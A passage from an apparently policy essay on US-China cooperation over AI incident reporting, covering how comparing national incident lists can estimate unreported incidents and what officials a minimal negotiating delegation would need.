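Suppose China traces 20 incidents in a year to American agents, and the United States had reported 12 of them. That suggests the United States reports 60% of incidents. If it reported 30 incidents in China in total, the estimated total is about 50 (30 ÷ 0.6). About 20 therefore went unreported, and China found eight of those, which leaves about 12 that are on neither government's list. The true number is probably higher, because obvious incidents are more likely to appear on both lists. The method also misses accidents that never leave the developer's own computers, so governments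 would still need evaluators or whistleblowers inside the company to find those.

Comparing lists can also reveal how a government gets its information. In 1958 Fedorov announced that the Soviet Union had detected 32 explosions in an American test series. The Americans had planned 32, but only 30 had worked. They concluded that the Soviet Union had not relied on the instruments under discussion, and it may have been listening to American radio traffic. China and the United States could avoid revealing their sources by giving their lists to a trusted third party, which would tell them only how many incidents appeared on both.

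### The smallest delegation

Five people from each country, plus interpreters, could answer these questions.

| Question | Lead negotiator | Regulator | Security official | Government tester | Company engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts? | Chooses the threshold | | | Judges the danger | Knows how often each kind happens |
| Who decides? | | Makes companies report | | Checks the company's version | Explains what happened |
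| What stays secret? | | | Clears government secrets | | Identifies company secrets |
| Who answers? | | | Runs the duty desk | | |
| How would anyone detect silence? | Decides how to respond | Penalises hidden incidents | Traces attacks on national networks | Estimates how many are missing | |

Each of the five does something the others cannot. The lead negotiator can commit the government, the regulator keeps companies from ignoring the agreement, and the security official can release classified evidence and answer the phone. The engineer also understands the models, but without the tester, the company would be judging its own failures. Without the engineer, officials would have to guess what developers can notice and how quickly.

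The engineer would be a witness without a vote, and so should leave before the bargaining starts. The other four could stay, though only the lead negotiator would speak for the government. One person could sometimes do two of these jobs. For example, if Congress gave the Commerce Department power to demand incident reports, the commerce secretary could both negotiate and regulate, reducing the American delegation to four.

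This is not a large group, given that China sent officials from six bodies to Geneva in 2024. Bessent and He could each appoint a lead negotiator, so the trade officials could keep control. To discuss a limit on the pace of AI development, however, each country would also need someone who knows how to check what a data centre is doing.

The United States and China would each have trouble filling one of the seats. The United States has good testers, but no federal agency has clear authority to make developers report accidents. China has regulators with that kind of power, but it would first have to give one of its testers an official mandate.
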